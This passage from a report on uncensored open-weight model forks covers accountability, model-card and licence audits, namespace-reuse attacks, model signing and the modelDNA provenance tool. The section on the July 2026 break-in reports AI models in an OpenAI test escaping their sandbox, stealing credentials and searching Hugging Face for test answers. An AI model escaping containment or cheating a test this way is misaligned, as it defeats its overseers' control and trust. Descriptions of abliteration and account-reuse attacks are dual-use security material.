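It is also unclear who would read these disclosures. Legal scholars have argued that compulsory disclosures such as nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. That is a reasonable answer for developers choosing a model to build on. It is less convincing for people who install a fork with one command, or use one on a website without knowing it, because they depend on someone else to have checked it.

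People can hold this view without taking a position on whether uncensored forks should exist. They could trust the label of a fork advertised as complying with every request, if independent tests confirmed it, and distrust a "safe" fork whose maker offered no evidence.

### Somebody must be answerable

A harmful answer from a fork may involve the lab that trained the original model, the person who changed it, the hub that hosted the fork, a company that sold access to it and the user who typed the request. Hartford holds users responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are for what they do with a knife or a car. People who want stronger accountability think some of the others should have duties too.

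Hadley starts with the laboratory, which has to act before it releases a model's weights because nobody can recall them afterwards. The owner of a closed model can still withdraw it if something goes wrong. He wants developers of the most advanced open models to try to remove their own safeguards and publish the results. If the safeguards come off and the model is very capable, he thinks the right response may be a restricted release or none at all. He knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test.

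Hadley would also place duties on hubs and inference providers, the latter being companies that run models on their own machines for customers. Inference providers matter most for the largest models, because almost nobody can run a model with 2.8 trillion weights at home. Most people would therefore use an uncensored version through a company, which can investigate its customers and cut them off.

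Some critics, such as Chris McGuire, focus on companies like Abliteration.ai that sell access to uncensored models. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcaster, expects a "grey market" to supply such models to companies, according to 商傳媒. 商傳媒 also reported that no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

Modifiers are harder to hold to account, because many publish under pseudonyms. Chae and colleagues propose doing so through licences that list prohibited uses, which anyone who changes or redistributes the model would have to accept. They concede that enforcement would be difficult, since laws differ between countries, violations are hard to detect and the licence holder may not have the money to sue.

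The main objection is that liability would deter developers from publishing weights. A laboratory that had to pay for harm caused by any fork couldn't estimate the cost in advance, so its safest choice would be to keep the weights private.

A related argument broke out in July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the domestic use of Chinese open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter defending open weights. Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that Huang said open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. Huang also argued that open models are easier to make safe because more people can examine them. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

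Anthropic replied that it had never called for a ban on open weights, and said that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing. The blogger Iaso (2026) wrote in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that the company's position still amounted to a ban. Both camps have commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models that compete with open ones. Nvidia sells the chips that run both and, according to Stokel-Walker, has bought Hugging Face.

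The objection is strongest against making laboratories liable for strangers' changes. A testing requirement is less open-ended because a developer can estimate what the tests will cost, although a rule that blocked release after a failed test could still keep weights private. The objection is weakest against holding a company responsible for a fork it sells access to. The company chose the model, earns money from it and can stop serving a customer, and its responsibility needn't make the original laboratory liable.

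Hadley values open models for their cost, privacy and independence from large providers, and says his proposals aren't an argument against them. He wants more research into refusals that nobody can remove without ruining the model. Chae and colleagues think developers who fear strict regulation should welcome better voluntary rules, since weak ones may lead governments to impose harsher ones.

### Where the views are compatible

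Andrew Arditi, who co-wrote the 2024 paper behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." He would like a middle way between models that their developers completely control and models with almost no restrictions, according to 何. He wants researchers to study how people could customise a model without removing all of its safeguards. Hartford similarly hopes that people can choose their own rules, but he wants to start with a model that has no refusals, while Arditi would keep some of the original protections.

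Better checking would help people on every side. A novelist who downloads Evenfall needs to know that the file is safe to open and that the model will write her villain. A hub needs to know that Evenfall descends from an uncensored fork before it can apply any rule about such forks. If someone later uses the model to commit fraud, a court may want to know whether greyfox, plotmill or the redistributor made the relevant change.

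One can also consistently let people modify models on their own computers while asking hubs not to distribute every result. Woodward, who wants a conversation about hosting, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, 何 reports. A hub could require people to apply for access to the riskiest forks. But the International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by the British government, warns that it can be difficult to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones once weights are public, according to WYSU.

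Weidmann is unlikely to accept that compromise. He wants everyone to have unrestricted models, and he is already working to keep Heretic available if hubs start removing abliterated models. The disagreement is partly about values, because people differ on how much risk to others is acceptable for a user's freedom.

### The facts in dispute

The four views also rely on different assumptions about how forks, hubs and the law work in practice. Seven questions matter most:

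1. What do model cards and licences tell a user? Leaving the choice to users makes more sense if they can find out what they are choosing. Chae and colleagues think that cards leave out too much and that common licences are a poor way to restrict harmful uses.

2. Can a user find out where a fork came from? If outsiders can trace a fork from its weights, a missing or false label matters less. If they can't, a user has to trust everyone who handled the model, and responsibility for a harmful change may be impossible to assign.

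3. Does an uncensored fork differ from its base only in refusing less? Weidmann says abliteration does nothing else. Hadley says that models without their safeguards can perform worse and behave very differently. If he is right, even a user who wants full compliance may get changes they didn't ask for.

4. Do safety-tuned, merged and quantized forks stay safe? Most critics of hubs concentrate on forks that advertise their lack of refusals. If routine changes can also weaken a model's refusals, searching for the word "uncensored" will miss some risky forks, and some modifiers will have caused a problem without meaning to.

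5. What can a user's own tests show? The case for user choice is stronger if an ordinary person can find serious faults before relying on a fork. It is weaker if finding them takes specialist equipment, or if a backdoor can stay hidden through any test the user is likely to run.

6. What does hub moderation do, and does removal work? Limits on hosting are worth more if they keep forks away from people who wouldn't make their own. They are worth less if copies quickly appear elsewhere or if anyone can produce a replacement with Heretic.

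7. Who answers when a fork causes harm? Existing law may already reach some of the people involved, in which case new duties might add little. If it reaches nobody but the user, the argument for new duties is stronger, but so is the need to find out whether they would stop laboratories from publishing weights.

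## What do model cards and licences tell a user?

Before downloading a fork from Hugging Face, users can read its name, model card and licence. Hartford's argument that users should decide for themselves is stronger if they can learn from those labels what they are getting. Audits of the hub show that popular models nearly always have a card and usually have a licence. Far fewer have a record of their training data or a safety assessment, and the hub checks very little of what publishers write.

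### What the hub checks

The uploader supplies most of a model card, although uploading software often fills in some of the structured fields. Hugging Face also infers how a fork relates to its parent, can work out many models' tasks from their configuration files, and tags a model with any research paper that the card links to.

The automatic checks mostly concern format. Hugging Face's *Repository Cards* documents a software library that validates a card when someone uploads it, but a valid entry can still be false. The uploader picks a licence from a menu or names a custom one, and the hub displays that choice even if the parent model has a different licence. Uploaders also decide whether to tag a model as unsuitable for some audiences. If they do, visitors must click through a message before they can read the card.

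Test scores can get more scrutiny. Hugging Face marks a score as "verified" if the evaluation ran on its own computing service with a particular testing tool. Anyone can propose a score for someone else's model, and the hub labels it "community" until the owner accepts it. A verified badge is stronger evidence than the uploader's word, but it covers only that benchmark, so a novelist couldn't use a verified science score to judge whether a fork will write her villain.

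### What the audits found

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found a card for 498, an explicit licence for 425 and some safety information for 376, but only 106 cards referred to an acceptable use policy, which is a developer's list of prohibited uses.

The safety figure is generous because the researchers searched for keywords from a US government list of AI risks, so a card could count merely by mentioning a risk. Information security was the most common subject, on 288 cards, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, on 256. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these keywords a model's documentation contained, so a popular model isn't necessarily well documented.

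Safety documentation depended more on the developer's habits. Meta and Google tended to use many safety keywords, while Alibaba's Qwen team tended to use few. Qwen models are a popular base for uncensored forks, so the makers of those forks often have little safety documentation to pass on.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested whether public information about a model could fill in a bill of materials, an inventory like those companies use to track the parts of their software. They ran a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads in a snapshot of 2.9 million. The tool awards each model up to 100 points. It multiplies the share of fields present in each of five categories by that category's weight, adds the results and deducts a penalty if too many important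 fields are missing.

The average score of 54.31 makes the cards look more complete than they are, because every model got the full 20 points for fields that describe the inventory itself, such as its format and serial number. The average model earned only about six of the 30 points for information that belongs in a model card. The tool found a licence for 73.1% of models, training datasets for 39.4%, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

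The tool also missed information. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards in *AI Transparency Atlas*, and about 60% covered uses the model was not meant for. They also found 947 section titles, including 97 for usage information, which helps explain why software overlooks so much. About 65% of their cards mentioned safety evaluation, though rarely in any depth. The 9.8% figure therefore probably underestimates how many cards discuss safety, while Chae and colleagues' 75.2% overestimates how many contain a useful assessment.

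A high score doesn't guarantee that a card is informative. The 269 models tied for the top score of 68.7 included many GGUF copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma. A redistributor can probably get most of those points by repeating the original developer's licence and links, without testing the copy.

Records of origin are much less complete across the whole hub. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in metadata for 1.92 million models in August 2025, 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Many of the rest had no base model to name because they were not forks, so these figures don't show how many fork makers hide a model's origin.

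For *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) used targeted searches to collect 191,375 repositories of small and derived models in May 2026, and found that 53.5% named a parent. Some of the others may be small models trained from scratch, but many are probably forks with no recorded parent. Users can't trace the lineage of those forks unless someone can establish parentage from the weights.

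Merges are especially hard to identify from their public records. Lu and colleagues wrote software to sort repositories by type, and one expert reviewed 60 of each type. The expert confirmed the software's label for every fine-tune, adapter and quantized copy, but for only 55% of the repositories in the category for merges and mixed cases. Repositories in that category often carried signs of several types. A visitor to a page like Evenfall's could have the same difficulty.

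| Audit | Models examined | Licence | Parent | Training data | Safety information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | 85.0% | – | – | 75.2% (keywords) |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | 73.1% | – | 39.4% | 9.8% (risk assessment) |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of varied types | – | – | – | About 65% (any mention of evaluation) |
| Lu and colleagues | 191,375 small or derived | 46.8% | 53.5% | – | – |
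| Jewitt and colleagues | 1.92 million | – | 29.6% | 7.1% | – |

### How licence terms disappear

A model's licence often sets conditions for anyone who passes the model on. Permissive licences such as Apache-2.0 and MIT allow almost any use, as long as the licence text and copyright notices stay with the model. Copyleft licences require people to release derived works on the same terms. Some AI licences also prohibit particular uses, and those restrictions generally extend to derivatives, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026).

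*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes the licence for a coding model released by BigCode, a research collaboration. Under the licence, anyone who shares a modified version must impose similar use restrictions and provide a model card at least as good as the original.

Licence terms can get lost as people modify and share a model. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a Gemma model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits uses such as sexual chatbots. Suppose someone fine-tunes a Gemma model for role-play and selects Apache-2.0 from the hub's menu. The fork's page then displays a licence with no restrictions on use, and visitors who filter for Apache models will find it. A redistributor copies the label onto a GGUF version. A developer who builds a sexual chatbot with that file may never learn that Google prohibits this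 use.

Laufer and colleagues found that when a fork of a Gemma model had a different licence label from its parent, the new label was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT. Across 320,065 links between parents and forks of all kinds, the label changed in about 15%, or roughly 48,000 cases. Most changes went from restrictive or company-written licences to permissive or copyleft ones. The researchers compared only labels, so some uploaders may have had permission to change the licence or included the original terms elsewhere.

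An accurate label can also be incomplete. Chae and colleagues point out that the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 carry both the MIT licence and the terms of the models they were built on. Anyone who fine-tunes one, as the makers of RealSafe-R1 did, has to pass on both sets of terms, and a user who sees only "MIT" would miss the second. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the Qwen model cards nor the licences mention it, so a user who reads only those won't know about the policy, whether or not a court would enforce it.

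Models labelled with permissive licences rarely include the licence text. Jewitt and colleagues looked for licence files in 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. Only 4.2% included the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers, only 7 had both. The popular text-matching model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache-2.0 label but no licence text, and the researchers linked it to 907 applications, whose developers therefore had no text to copy.

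The search covered only files with likely names, but it found 93.6% of what full scans found. A company that redistributes a model without these files could face legal trouble. Their absence matters less to someone running a fork at home, because the licence label still shows what the publisher meant to allow.

Developers drop still more licence terms when they build applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced nearly 7,000 models into code on GitHub and classified 35.5% of the links between a model and an application as licence conflicts. Most of the conflicts arose when a developer used a model with use restrictions in an application with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of applications using such models had the same type of licence as the model.

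That last figure probably exaggerates the problem. A developer may put a permissive licence on their own code as long as they also pass on the model's terms, so a different label doesn't prove that they broke an agreement. The overall rate also depends on the rules used to judge a conflict. Under the rules of a European Commission tool, which doesn't cover most AI licences, the rate was 3.2%. Still, people who use a fork through an application are unlikely to learn about restrictions that its developer has dropped.

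Forgotten conditions in a component's licence can still affect a fork. Gorwa and Veale describe how Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned model that generated singing by China's leader, Xi Jinping. Staff cited the custom licence of a component the model relied on and said that people were using the model for political purposes. Someone who had read only the fork's own label might not have expected the removal.

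### What individual forks disclose

Lu and colleagues use MobileLLM-R1-360M, a small reasoning model, as an example of good documentation. Its card identifies it as a fine-tune and cites the relevant research paper, and the hub's family tree names its parent. The code, training recipe, data sources and a licence for research use are public. A reader can inspect the recipe and, with enough computing power, try to repeat the training. Until someone does, users have only the publisher's word that this recipe produced these weights.

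Few uncensored forks come with that much evidence. For Audnai's abliterated GLM-5.3, the only evidence of the parent model and the refusal rate is the account's own claims. Readers with the right equipment could measure the refusal rate on their own prompts, but that wouldn't show whether the fork had also become worse at arithmetic or more likely to invent facts.

The documentation for the safety-tuned RealSafe-R1 gives more detail because it describes the training examples. Readers can judge whether the method is sensible, but they would need to run tests to confirm that the model refuses more and reasons as well as before. A school would also want to know how often the model refuses harmless questions.

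Hugging Face advises people who upload quantized copies to link to the original model and document any difference in performance. Visitors to Evenfall's GGUF page can compare the model's file size with its parent's, but they have no evidence about how quantization affected its refusals if the redistributor ran no tests.

### In defence of brief cards

A hobbyist who uploads a fork after an evening's work is unlikely to have the skills or time to complete a full model card. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work among a developer, a project organiser and someone who studies how technology affects society, though one person can fill all three roles. Requiring a full card might produce more placeholder text or discourage people from publishing at all.

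Publishers mostly blame a lack of time for incomplete documentation. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them in applications. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. About 64% said time pressure often or always got in the way, and about 13% said the same of competition. These answers suggest that most gaps come from haste, though publishers may not readily admit to hiding something.

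Many forks also need less documentation of their own because the parent's covers the architecture and original training. Laufer and colleagues found that a fork's card was about half as long as its parent's on average, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card may be fine if it links to the parent and describes the change.

Relying on the original model's card works best for facts that the fork's maker didn't alter. It doesn't work for safety test results, because fine-tuning, abliteration and merging can all change how a model responds. A maker who can't run new tests can at least add a sentence saying that nobody has tested the fork, which would stop readers from assuming that the original laboratory's results still apply.

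### Shorter, more useful cards

Several researchers want to standardise a small amount of information about each model. Lu and colleagues propose seven fields: the model's type, the form of its files, any related paper, its relationship to its parent model, the strength of the evidence for that relationship, what the publisher has released, and the licence. They want to help libraries catalogue models, so they leave out how a model behaves. Mamirov and colleagues suggest 20 to 30 machine-readable fields, including intended uses, benchmarks and known risks.

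Chae and colleagues propose a rewritten Apache licence that would require people to pass on the model card, in place of the usual copyright notice, along with the list of prohibited uses. Restrictions and documentation would then stay together, at least when uploaders obeyed the licence. Chae and colleagues also suggest asking people to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, which would help only those who download from the hub.

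Ajibode and colleagues asked users and publishers what would help most. Users' top choices included a compulsory model card template and a requirement to disclose parent models, while publishers preferred standard names, strict version numbers and a visual family tree. The two groups also disagreed about where to put 16 of the 20 kinds of information in the survey, so even a diligent publisher may put something where users don't look.

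For forks, the most useful short card would name the exact parent, describe the change, list any inherited restrictions and report tests run after the change. Hubs could fill in the parent's name and the inherited restrictions automatically when the parent is on the same site. Checking for blanks is cheap. Mamirov and colleagues used AI models to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Their system measures how much publishers disclose but can't verify it, so a dishonest publisher could still score well.

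### Would fuller cards change what people choose?

In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 37.5% of respondents called documentation critical when choosing a model, second only to model size at 40.3%. Only 8.3% said the same of popularity signals such as likes. Some said they had given up on a model when they couldn't find essential information. But only about 5% of invited users took part, and all of them built applications. People who install a fork at home may choose differently.

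Download figures, however, suggest that documentation has little influence on which models people choose. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation. This doesn't prove that people ignore cards, because a famous developer or a very capable model could attract downloads despite poor documentation, and users may care about details that a keyword count misses.

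A randomised experiment on a hub would give a clearer answer. Some visitors would see the existing cards for a set of forks, while others would see a short standard summary of each fork's parent model, what was changed, any inherited restrictions and independent test results. Researchers could then compare which forks the two groups downloaded and whether they were still using them a month later. The experiment would need to include people with different purposes, because a novelist and a school should react differently to the same refusal rate. It would also need to cover programs such as Ollama, where a user can install a fork without opening its card on Hugging Face.

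Chae and colleagues suggest similar experiments with developers, along with long-term comparisons of how often people misuse well-documented and poorly documented models. They acknowledge that cause and effect would be hard to prove. If the summaries led people to choose forks that suited their purpose, the case for leaving the choice to users would be stronger. If people still chose mainly by size and reputation, fuller cards would be more useful to auditors and hubs than to users.

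## Can a user find out where a fork came from?

Cryptographic signatures can show a user who published a fork and whether the file has changed since, but only if the publisher signed it and the user checks the signature. Software that compares weights can often identify the foundation model behind a fork, even if the model card omits it. It is much worse at identifying the hobbyists who modified the model at intermediate steps, and it can't show how their changes affected its behaviour.

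### What an account name proves

A model's address on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name, as in greyfox/Tarn-8B-Uncensored. Only one account can hold a name at a time, so a file at that address normally came from someone with access to the greyfox account. A user can't tell from the account name who that person is, and the name can pass to somebody else.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, showed how an attacker could exploit deleted Hugging Face accounts. When a user or organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the name again. The new owner can upload a different model at the old address, and any program that still requests the model by name will download the replacement.

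If the original model disappeared, developers would probably notice, because their programs would stop working until someone recreated it. They are less likely to notice when an organisation moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one, because Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address. But if an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's file.

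Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts. On each service, they gained remote access to the machine running the model by registering an abandoned name and uploading a model that contained their own code. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue every day and blocks models whose owners have disappeared. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects.

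Developers can guard against this by requesting an exact version of a repository by its identifier, instead of whatever file is currently under the name. Someone who finds a fork through a search or a link has no earlier version to compare it with.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length number that a program calculates from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and constructing a second file with the same hash is impractical. If a user's copy has the same hash as the publisher's, the two files are identical.

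A matching hash doesn't show who made the file. An attacker who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this problem by tying the hash to a key that only the publisher holds.

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, has a standard for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works like this:

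1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for each file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

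If every check succeeds, the user has the files that the key's owner signed, but still needs to know whose key it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, links a signature to an online identity that the user can specify when checking the signature. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore partly because it prevents an attacker from secretly giving different users different versions of a model.

A valid signature from greyfox would prove that someone with greyfox's key signed these exact files. It wouldn't prove that greyfox described the training honestly, or reveal greyfox's real name.

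Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically when authors upload them. This would suit hobbyists because they wouldn't have to learn a new tool.

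Checking signatures is less convenient. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that run models on servers still have to arrange the checks themselves. Red Hat distributes an add-on that verifies a model before it starts, but it only checks models that an administrator has marked. Someone who installs a fork at home can run a verification command if the maker has signed the fork.

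### The July 2026 break-in

Signatures can also protect users if an intruder gets into the hub. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test, according to the timeline in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The test measured how well the models could exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had escaped an isolated environment and looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face.

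On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said the company had checked its published software packages and found them clean. The company released a longer account on 27 July, after reconstructing about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes that account's conclusion that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and had not affected any hosted models.

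There is therefore no reason to think the break-in changed anyone's fork, but most users have to trust Hugging Face on this. The intruder stole credentials and moved through several internal systems. Someone with similar access and a different goal might have replaced both a model and the hash on its page. A signature would expose the replacement if the publisher kept the private key outside Hugging Face and the user checked the signature. A user who had saved the hash before the break-in could also detect the change.

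### When someone quantizes a signed model

A signature covers only the files the publisher signed. As *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out, every fine-tuned or quantized version needs new hashes and a new signature. Even if the laboratory had signed Tarn-8B-Instruct, its signature wouldn't cover Evenfall's GGUF file. The redistributor could sign that file, but a dishonest redistributor could sign a tampered copy just as easily.

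Outsiders could check a quantized copy by quantizing the original themselves and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether this was possible for the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weight file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, although the necessary weights and calibration data were available for 148.

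The missing information was the build environment, which includes the processor type, the compiler that built the quantization program, and its arithmetic settings. Small rounding differences between environments can change the numbers in the finished file. GGUF has no field for these details, and none of the model cards included them.

Some of these files can be reproduced when enough details are known. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories that disclosed more than most, but couldn't reproduce any of the Q4_K_M files from the information on the model cards. After adding a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on x86, the type of processor in most PCs.

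Liu and Tsai also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the platforms they tested. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. Redistributors could therefore use it to make many copies easier to check. For comparison, Liu and Tsai cite continuous tests that rebuild over 96% of the software packages in Debian, a version of Linux, byte for byte.

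Without an exact match, a user has to decide whether a small difference is harmless. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among ordinary rounding differences. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted change at all.

### Two disputes over origin

A publisher can sign a file correctly and still give a false account of where its weights came from. In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied the accusation.

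*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recounts that people argued for days about a correlation of 0.927 between two models before seeing how unrelated models compared. Those correlations were usually about 0.3 to 0.7, which made 0.927 look much more suspicious. The anonymous group that reported the figure later had its repository go offline, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis. The correlation is evidence of shared ancestry, but a single statistic from an anonymous source couldn't settle the dispute.

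In September 2024, promoters of Reflection-70B presented it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but members of the AI community compared its weights with those of other models and concluded that the claims didn't hold up. They could do this because the weights were public, but the comparison still took skill and time.

A false origin can lead users to rely on the wrong licence or the wrong test results. A company might build a product on a fork presented as an improved version of one model, and later discover that it had used a different model.

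### How modelDNA compares weights

Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA in July 2026 to make such comparisons routine. A user enters the name of a Hugging Face repository, and the tool compares the model with a database of 37 foundation models. The scan takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion weights and doesn't need a GPU.

The tool downloads only the parts of the model it needs, some 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. Files in the common safetensors format start with an index that gives the name, shape and location of each tensor, or block of weights, and the tool reads this index first to find those parts.

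To choose those parts, the tool uses each large matrix's role in the model and its layer number to seed a random-number generator, which selects 32 stretches of 16,384 weights, or 524,288 in all. The tool always samples the same positions in two matrices with the same role, layer and shape. It can therefore compare the 900th sampled weight in one model with the 900th in another, even if their makers named the matrices differently.

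It can also sample GGUF files by converting the selected weights back from their compressed form. In one test, it read 149 MB of a 4.4 GB four-bit copy of Mistral-7B. The sample's cosine similarity to the original model was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

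The tool uses the samples, along with some smaller parts of the model that it reads in full, to calculate four kinds of signal:

| Signal | What the tool compares | Changes it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Layer curves | How widely the weights vary in each layer | Fine-tuning and further pretraining |
| Small vectors | Biases and the values that scale each layer's activity | Heavy further training |
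| Sampled weights | Cosine similarity at matching positions | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Spectra | The largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs | Reordering or rotating the model's internal units |

The analysis of Pangu relied on layer curves. Using all four signals makes it less likely that one coincidence will decide the result.

A logistic formula then combines the average scores for each signal into a probability that one model derives from the other:

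$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1s_1+b_2s_2+b_3s_3+b_4s_4)}}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the four average similarities, and $b_0$ to $b_4$ are numbers that Bin Adil and Aamir fitted using artificial families of models. They didn't allow $b_1$ to $b_4$ to be negative, so greater similarity can never lower the probability. If the tool can't calculate a signal, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence doesn't count as a match.

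The tool counts a probability of at least 0.90 as a match. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. If two related base models score within 0.03 of each other, it reports a tie. Its eight possible verdicts include a copy, a quantized copy, a fine-tune, a likely merge, no match and insufficient evidence.

Bin Adil and Aamir made the tool cautious because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. A blank base_model field never counts as a contradiction. The tool raises a warning only when the publisher names a parent and the weights strongly contradict that claim.

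### How well it worked

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models and 8 candidate base models. They took the correct answers from developers' documentation rather than the base_model field, which they wanted to check. The 15 included Dolphin-2.9, from Hartford's family of uncensored models.

They scored 13 of the models and excluded two for which they expected the tool to abstain. The tool ranked the correct parent first for all 13 and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest for a wrong one was 0.660, which fell in the inconclusive range.

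This is a very small test. A tool that found the right parent only 80% of the time would still get 13 out of 13 about once in 18 attempts. A tool that wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs would have about a 12% chance of making no mistakes in 107 independent comparisons. The real comparisons repeatedly used the same few models, so they provide less evidence than independent ones would. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the result as no errors at this scale, and plan to expand the test to 300 pairs.

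The two models set aside show some gaps in the tool's coverage. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It gave no verdict on a GPTQ-quantized copy because it couldn't read the compressed weights, although it still ranked the right parent first.

The tool can mistake a fine-tuned model for a quantized copy, which matters particularly for uncensored forks. It correctly found the parent of Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b but labelled the model a quantized copy because fine-tuning had barely changed the weights. In four-bit files, rounding can also change the weights as much as light fine-tuning does. Someone could lightly modify Tarn to refuse less, quantize the result and label it a plain copy of the laboratory's model. The tool might correctly identify Tarn as the parent but be unable to tell whether anything besides the precision had changed.

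### Recovering the proportions of a merge

modelDNA can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average at each position, and the tool samples the same positions in every model. A sample from the merge should therefore be the same weighted average of its parents' samples:

$$y=\sum_i a_i x_i,\qquad \sum_i a_i=1$$

Here $y$ is the sample from the merge, each $x_i$ is a sample from a candidate parent, and $a_i$ is that candidate's share. If the software solved for the shares directly, a small amount of noise could produce very different estimates, because fine-tunes of the same base are almost identical.

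It helps to include the shared base as a candidate, $x_0$, and subtract it from everything. Because the shares add up to one, the base's share is $1-\sum_{i\ge1}a_i$. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

$$y=\left(1-\sum_{i\ge1}a_i\right)x_0+\sum_{i\ge1}a_i x_i$$

Moving $x_0$ to the left-hand side gives:

$$y-x_0=\sum_{i\ge1}a_i(x_i-x_0)$$

The software only has to account for how the merged model's weights differ from the base model's. Separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in very different directions, so their contributions are easier to distinguish.

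In an invented sample of three weights, the base is (1, 2, 3), the parents are (1.1, 2, 3) and (1, 2.1, 3), and the merge is (1.03, 2.07, 3). The parents' cosine similarity is over 0.999, so they look almost the same. Subtracting the base leaves (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0) for the parents and (0.03, 0.07, 0) for the merge. The first parent's share is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, and the second's is 0.07/0.1 = 0.7. These add up to one, so the unmodified base has no share.

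Real samples contain hundreds of thousands of weights and some noise, so the tool chooses the shares that minimize the total squared error. It then measures how much smaller this error is than the error from the best single parent. An exact merge removes nearly all of the single-parent error. An unrelated second candidate can remove about a quarter by chance, so the tool labels the model a merge only if the error falls by at least 30%.

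Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on merges with published recipes. For NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, whose maker had varied the proportions from layer to layer, the estimates for the attention layers followed the published curve with a correlation of 0.999. The proportions for Monarch-7B also came out close:

| Parent of Monarch-7B | Published share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
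| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

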